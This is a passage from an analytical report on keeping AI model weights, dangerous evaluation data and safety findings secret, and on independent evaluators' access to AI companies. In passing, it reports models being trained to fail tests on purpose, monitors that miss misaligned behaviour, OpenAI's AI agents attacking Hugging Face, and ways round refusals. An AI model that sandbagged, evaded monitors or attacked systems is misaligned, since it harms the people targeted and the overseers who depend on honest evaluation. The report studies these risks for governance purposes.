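The developer has to trust that inspector, and the scientists have to trust the developer, because whoever runs the room can see unfinished research and might cite a security risk to delay results that embarrass the company. A public body could run the room instead, but it would then need its own copy of the weights, and its staff would also be able to leak them.

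Special hardware could let scientists use the weights in their own laboratory. The weights would arrive encrypted, and a protected chip would decrypt them only while running approved operations. This replaces some trust in the scientists with trust in the chip's maker and the building's physical security. RAND lists breaking into such hardware as a method of attack, and an attacker would have plenty of time to try it on a machine kept in a laboratory.

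### Marked copies

If recipients must have the files, the developer can mark each copy, as GISAID marked its data. Mistral's leaked model was watermarked, and the company may have used the watermark to identify the customer, though Mensch did not say how it did so in his statement. People can try to remove a mark by altering the weights or comparing two copies. The developer also has to be honest about the marks, because it holds the records that would prove a member guilty.

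Even if marks let the developer trace every leak, the penalties might be too small to deter leakers. In the earlier examples, expulsion, a fine and a prison term together would cost a leaker about $6 million. A rival that could save even a tenth of GPT-4's reported training cost could afford a bribe of nearly $8 million. Rivals would offer less for a model that open-weight developers were about to match, so the penalties should deter better as a model ages.

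### RAND's security levels

RAND has also tried to define what security an organisation needs to protect weights from attackers of different strengths. It interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover of the building. It then set five security levels (SL), each meant to withstand a stronger class of attacker than the last.

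| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | Those powers' highest-priority operations |

RAND judged eight of the 38 methods likely to be feasible only for the top two classes of attacker. The experts agreed on the danger from insiders, but disagreed much more about what states can do than about what criminals can. RAND also warns that weights will be significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services operate against targets on their own soil. A secure building does not solve this problem, which is another form of state compulsion.

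Nobody knows for certain whether a system meets SL5, because the attackers it should stop have methods that defenders have never seen. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, gives a first set of SL5 requirements for data centres, but says only that a system meeting them "could plausibly thwart" these attackers' operations. An organisation that adopts the standard still has to trust its staff, its suppliers and whoever certifies it.

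Reputation alone can't secure a trust network, because an attacker needs only one copy of the weights and the network is no more secure than its weakest member. If ten institutions each had a 95% chance of repelling a determined attack, and the attacker tried all of them, the chance that all ten would repel it is only about 60%. Universities choose colleagues for their research, and a department full of honest people may have security far below SL3. The network would need specialists to inspect members' security before sending them anything, which would make it more like a licensing authority.

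### The case for sharing with outside researchers

Despite these risks, there are good reasons to let some outsiders have weights. AISI notes that certain kinds of safety research require them, including work by its own Model Transparency team. A scientist who wants to know whether a model has learned to hide something may need to examine its internal calculations, because its answers could be part of the deception. Someone testing how easily a thief could remove a model's safeguards has to be able to alter the model. Meta argued more broadly in 2023 that restricted access had prevented researchers from understanding how and why language models work, and so from reducing bias and false information.

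Holding the weights also makes researchers independent of the developer, which cannot withdraw their copy because it dislikes the findings. Another laboratory can repeat an experiment on exactly the same model. Hosted models change, sometimes without notice, so a result may be impossible to check a few months later.

However, much of this work does not need the most dangerous model. Scientists can develop their methods on open-weight models that are months behind the frontier, then apply them to the newest model in a secure room. The case for sending out copies is strongest when a model behaves differently from anything public and outsiders need to check the developer's account of it. A handful of people at two or three well-protected institutions could do this checking, and that is about as many as the leak formula allows for seven months.

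### Is openness safer than a private circle?

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, described the main weakness of a private circle after the LLaMA leak. He told CyberScoop that Meta had tried to balance openness and caution, but the model was now "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Only law-abiding people respected the licence. Publishing the weights from the start would at least have given defenders the same access as attackers and prevented any gatekeeper from favouring its friends.

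Hugging Face faced a similar imbalance while investigating an intrusion. It first sent its logs to leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials private. Vetted access might have kept the requests from being blocked, but a company under attack cannot wait days for approval.

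Some commentators think restriction is already pointless. In June, Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that attackers would soon have these abilities whatever Anthropic did. This was premature, because the leading open-weight model then matched closed models from before Mythos. But by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's three new simulated networks. Mythos 5 was still available only to vetted users, and the restriction had given defenders about five extra months.

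Five months is worth having, and open publication would have given it up. In the illustrative network of 60, the secret has a 70% chance of lasting seven months, whereas publishing the weights gives attackers the model on the first day. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made a related point about LLaMA, writing that nobody fully knows what a new model can do, so each widely distributed one is another roll of the dice. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this argument, but publishing cannot be reversed if the model turns out to be worse than its developer thought. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

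Recent events have made some supporters of openness less certain. After a run of critical software flaws in October 2026, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise. He also took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. These flaws do not settle the argument, because both attackers and defenders look for flaws.

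A private circle could avoid Meserole's worst case by adopting a rule from the Dirty Frag embargo, where Kim and the list had agreed to publish everything if an outsider released the exploit. Members could agree in advance that if the weights became freely available, the developer would tell everyone and give defenders immediate access to the same model. This rule would not help if a thief kept the copy secret, and it would require the developer to admit its failure promptly.

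Z.ai has used a simpler arrangement that needs no trusted circle. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company launched GLM-5.3 in August but held back the weights while it finished safety work. By October the model was the top open-weight entry on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. As with GPT-2, only the developer had to keep the weights secret, and only for a short time. Lee's experiment with Firefox shows that the model was still dangerous when the delay ended, so the benefit of a delay depends on what defenders repair in those weeks.

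## Sharing dangerous evaluation data and findings

The outside scientists with the best claim to a model's weights are often evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities and faults in their safeguards. Even an evaluator who only uses a hosted model collects material that could do harm if it leaked. Some test questions have answers that would help an attacker. Other tests contain nothing dangerous but stop working once a developer has trained a model on them. Evaluators also write reports on weaknesses, such as wording that gets past a model's refusals or misbehaviour that the developer's monitors miss.

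| Material | Harm from a leak | How long it must stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions and answers | An attacker learns something useful | Until the answers are easy to find elsewhere, perhaps decades |
| Private test questions | Scores no longer measure what a model can do | Until models get nearly everything right, or the evaluator writes a new test |
| Reports of weaknesses | Attackers exploit the weakness | Until the developer fixes it, usually in days or months |

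### Questions about weapons

The questions in the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) need to be kept away from attackers and out of AI training data. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the Center for AI Safety introduced the test with other researchers in April 2025. It covers why laboratory experiments go wrong, which is practical knowledge that people usually gain by working in a lab. Expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. The test's makers share the questions with selected developers and researchers, who can publish a model's score without publishing the questions.

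*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of the model Beam, illustrates what the public learns from such a score. The developer used only the 107 questions, out of 279, that need no images. Experts had scored 21.1% on these, and Beam was among the best-performing models. Readers cannot check the questions or the marking, and with so few questions, chance can move a score near 50% by about nine points either way. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a leak would probably do more to make the test less reliable than to help an attacker. A leak from the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which the developer also used, might be worse, because that test focuses on pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use in weapons.

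Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published about 3,670 multiple-choice questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) but withheld the most hazardous material. More than half of the published questions are on cybersecurity, and most of the rest are on biology. They cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, on the theory that a model that knows a lot about the neighbouring subjects probably knows some of the dangerous one too.

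The WMDP questions are public and still in use. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) used them to test a method of unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge. A good method lowers the WMDP score towards 25%, the score expected from guessing, without changing the score on a test of general knowledge. But a low score on public proxy questions can't prove that the dangerous knowledge is gone, because a developer could train a model to fail them while it could still answer more hazardous ones. Checking for this requires private questions, which an archive like the IBBIS scheme could hold.

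### When a model has seen the test

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include questions later used to test it. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a test without memorisation and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of it. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. On a test of dangerous abilities, that makes the model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that wanted its model to look safe could instead train it to answer leaked questions incorrectly.

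Testing a hosted model also exposes the questions, because the model's developer can log them. The ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract puzzles, therefore keeps two hidden sets. It uses one, which it calls "semi-private", to test hosted models and reserves the other for competition entries that run without an internet connection.

Some evaluators mark their files with a canary string, a long random sequence of characters. Developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. A model that can complete the string from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on text containing it, because the chance of guessing 32 random hexadecimal digits is about one in 3 × 10³⁸.

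BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from 2022, included a canary string, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and it left those tests out of its published results. A canary string helps only if developers look for it, and it misses partial copies, since someone who pastes a question into a forum usually leaves out the string. A model may also learn the string from an article about contamination without having been trained on the test.

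Evaluators can get better evidence of contamination by holding some questions back and comparing a model's scores on the exposed and hidden sets. Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of 250 exposed questions and 40% of 50 equally hard hidden ones. An uncontaminated model would show a gap at least that large about one time in ten. With 250 hidden questions, it would do so only about one time in 80. However, a large hidden set takes a lot of expert time to produce when each question takes hours or days to write.

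### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI needed money to commission the problems for FrontierMath, a test of very hard, unpublished problems written by mathematicians, which it introduced in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had paid for the work. In January 2025 it confirmed that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

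According to Epoch, OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI trained on them. Epoch's agreement had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and some of the mathematicians said they hadn't known that OpenAI would have privileged access. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that the organization should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

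The FrontierMath case involved capture rather than a leak. Readers took the benchmark for a neutral comparison, but OpenAI, one of the competitors, had paid for it and could study most of the answers. The gatekeeper had allowed OpenAI to see the problems, which would not help anyone build a weapon. A developer can gain from such access without training on the problems, for example by choosing between versions of a model according to how well they score.

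The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The drop does not prove contamination, because OpenAI had tested a different version that may have used much more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. But given OpenAI's access, outsiders could not rule contamination out. If Epoch had disclosed this access from the start, readers could have treated the 25% figure with more caution, and the mathematicians could have decided whether they still wanted to contribute.

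### Who hears about a weakness

Developers have more reason to share reports of weaknesses than test questions, because wording that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members (then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had signed an information-sharing agreement. The agreement covers weaknesses in models and safeguards, attempts to exploit them, and abilities that could lead to large-scale harm.

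If ten people at each of the six companies read a report, 60 people know the secret. By the earlier estimate, a group that size can keep a secret fairly safely for a week, but not for a year, so the arrangement suits faults that the companies can fix quickly. Outsiders have no record like Openwall's showing how much the companies tell each other. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates leading AI models, gives a reason to suspect that it is not much. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra writes that developers have tried sharing safety evidence privately, but that this is very difficult because giving competitors detailed information is socially and legally awkward. In Cotra's experience, developers learn about each other's work mainly from publications.

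Government institutes also look for weaknesses. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that it had fixed them within one business day. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had redesigned part of its safeguards after AISI found a way around them. A redesign takes longer than a patch, so the flaw must stay secret for longer. Neither company's fix would help people running an open-weight model with a similar flaw. Some government testers use classified benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check.

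Private evaluators usually work under contract. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that would give developers time to fix a problem before the evaluator publishes it, and would let them request redactions. This embargo needs a fixed end date, like the one on linux-distros, because otherwise a developer could delay an embarrassing report by fixing the problem slowly.

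An evaluator that works with several developers is also an attractive target for thieves. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In March, attackers stole a key METR used to run public models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. A successful break-in could have exposed several developers' secrets at once, much as the intruder at vendor-sec could read every distributor's reports.

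### What METR saw and the public did not

Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models has a private version and a redacted public one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information relevant to the company's safety work could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic lets evaluators see more than the public, and they publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

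METR's staff read the private version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the danger that models might act against their developers' intentions. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

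The redactions therefore made Anthropic's monitoring look better than it was, whether or not the company intended that. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions, since examples of what monitors miss could help someone evade them. METR's review corrected the impression without revealing the examples, but readers have to trust METR's description of them.

Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR reports that its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's checks. That is to Anthropic's credit, but it is weak evidence of how companies use vetoes in general, because the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

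A second review came out on 5 November under better terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

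In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's report disclosed about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was.

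### OpenAI's embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, after OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development.

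In October, Anthropic began giving outside evaluators internal access, starting with six people from METR. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that the six can use almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations for a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of its terms.

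| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk team | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Limits on publication | Redactions, which METR can disclose | Redactions, and restrictions on using what employees say | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

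METR will also study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) and will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, but he welcomes the pilot as a whole and considers the partners credible. He concludes that the pilot does not fulfil Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access.

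Other critics were harsher. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx considers interviews important because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

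Apollo Research's terms bar it from publishing information based on what OpenAI employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule guards against publishing gossip, and Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. But if a problem left no written trace, an employee's account may be the only evidence of it, and OpenAI then decides whether the public hears the details.

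Transluce faces a more serious restriction. It will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish results only about released models. If the worst problems arise during development, as Apollo argues, they may first appear in models that Transluce cannot discuss publicly. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, so people other than the executives will know about any problems, but the public will have to rely on the committee to act on them.

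### Can an evaluator criticise a company it depends on?

Conflicts of interest over payment are easier to remove than those over access. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the costs of computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. But evaluators still need access, and the threat of losing it can discourage them from criticising the company, just as the threat of exclusion discourages members of a trust network from leaking.

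The earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of the pressure. Suppose access is worth $1 million a year to an evaluator in grants and influence, *δ* is 0.9, and a harsh report carries a 20% chance of permanent exclusion. Future access is then worth $9 million, so the expected cost of publishing the report is 20% of that, or $1.8 million. If the contract made retaliation difficult and cut the chance of exclusion to 5%, the expected cost would fall to $450,000.

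Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to decline the work under the rules for financial auditors. Close ties can help an evaluator understand what a company is doing, but they also discourage accusations, as in other trust networks.

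METR's record is better than this criticism would predict. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, found its evidence inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no". The reviews in October and November were also critical. However, METR agreed each time that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR gave reasons for these judgements, and they may all have been honest, but none required Anthropic to stop using or selling a model. A review that did would be a much stronger test of METR's independence and of Anthropic's willingness to keep giving it access.

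Publishing the terms would make it easier to see where that pressure operates. Transluce will report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can judge which claims it could check. It will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make different evaluators' terms easier to compare. A company that refuses a reasonable request would then suffer some damage to its reputation.

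Transparency does not guarantee an evaluator continued access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and will negotiate any follow-up in 2027. A contract could guarantee access for a fixed period whatever the evaluator finds, set a deadline for publication, and let someone outside the company rule on redactions. Transluce can currently take disputes to the board committee, which is separate from OpenAI's management but still part of its governance. GISAID's Compliance Board has the same weakness.

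Using several evaluators would reduce the damage if one became too friendly with the company it evaluates, but the company could still invite back only the most lenient. Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which of them do good work. Cotra says METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident came fairly close to this, although METR described its methods without publishing the prompts or code. Some evidence will always be too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so readers will still have to rely on the evaluator's judgement for that part.
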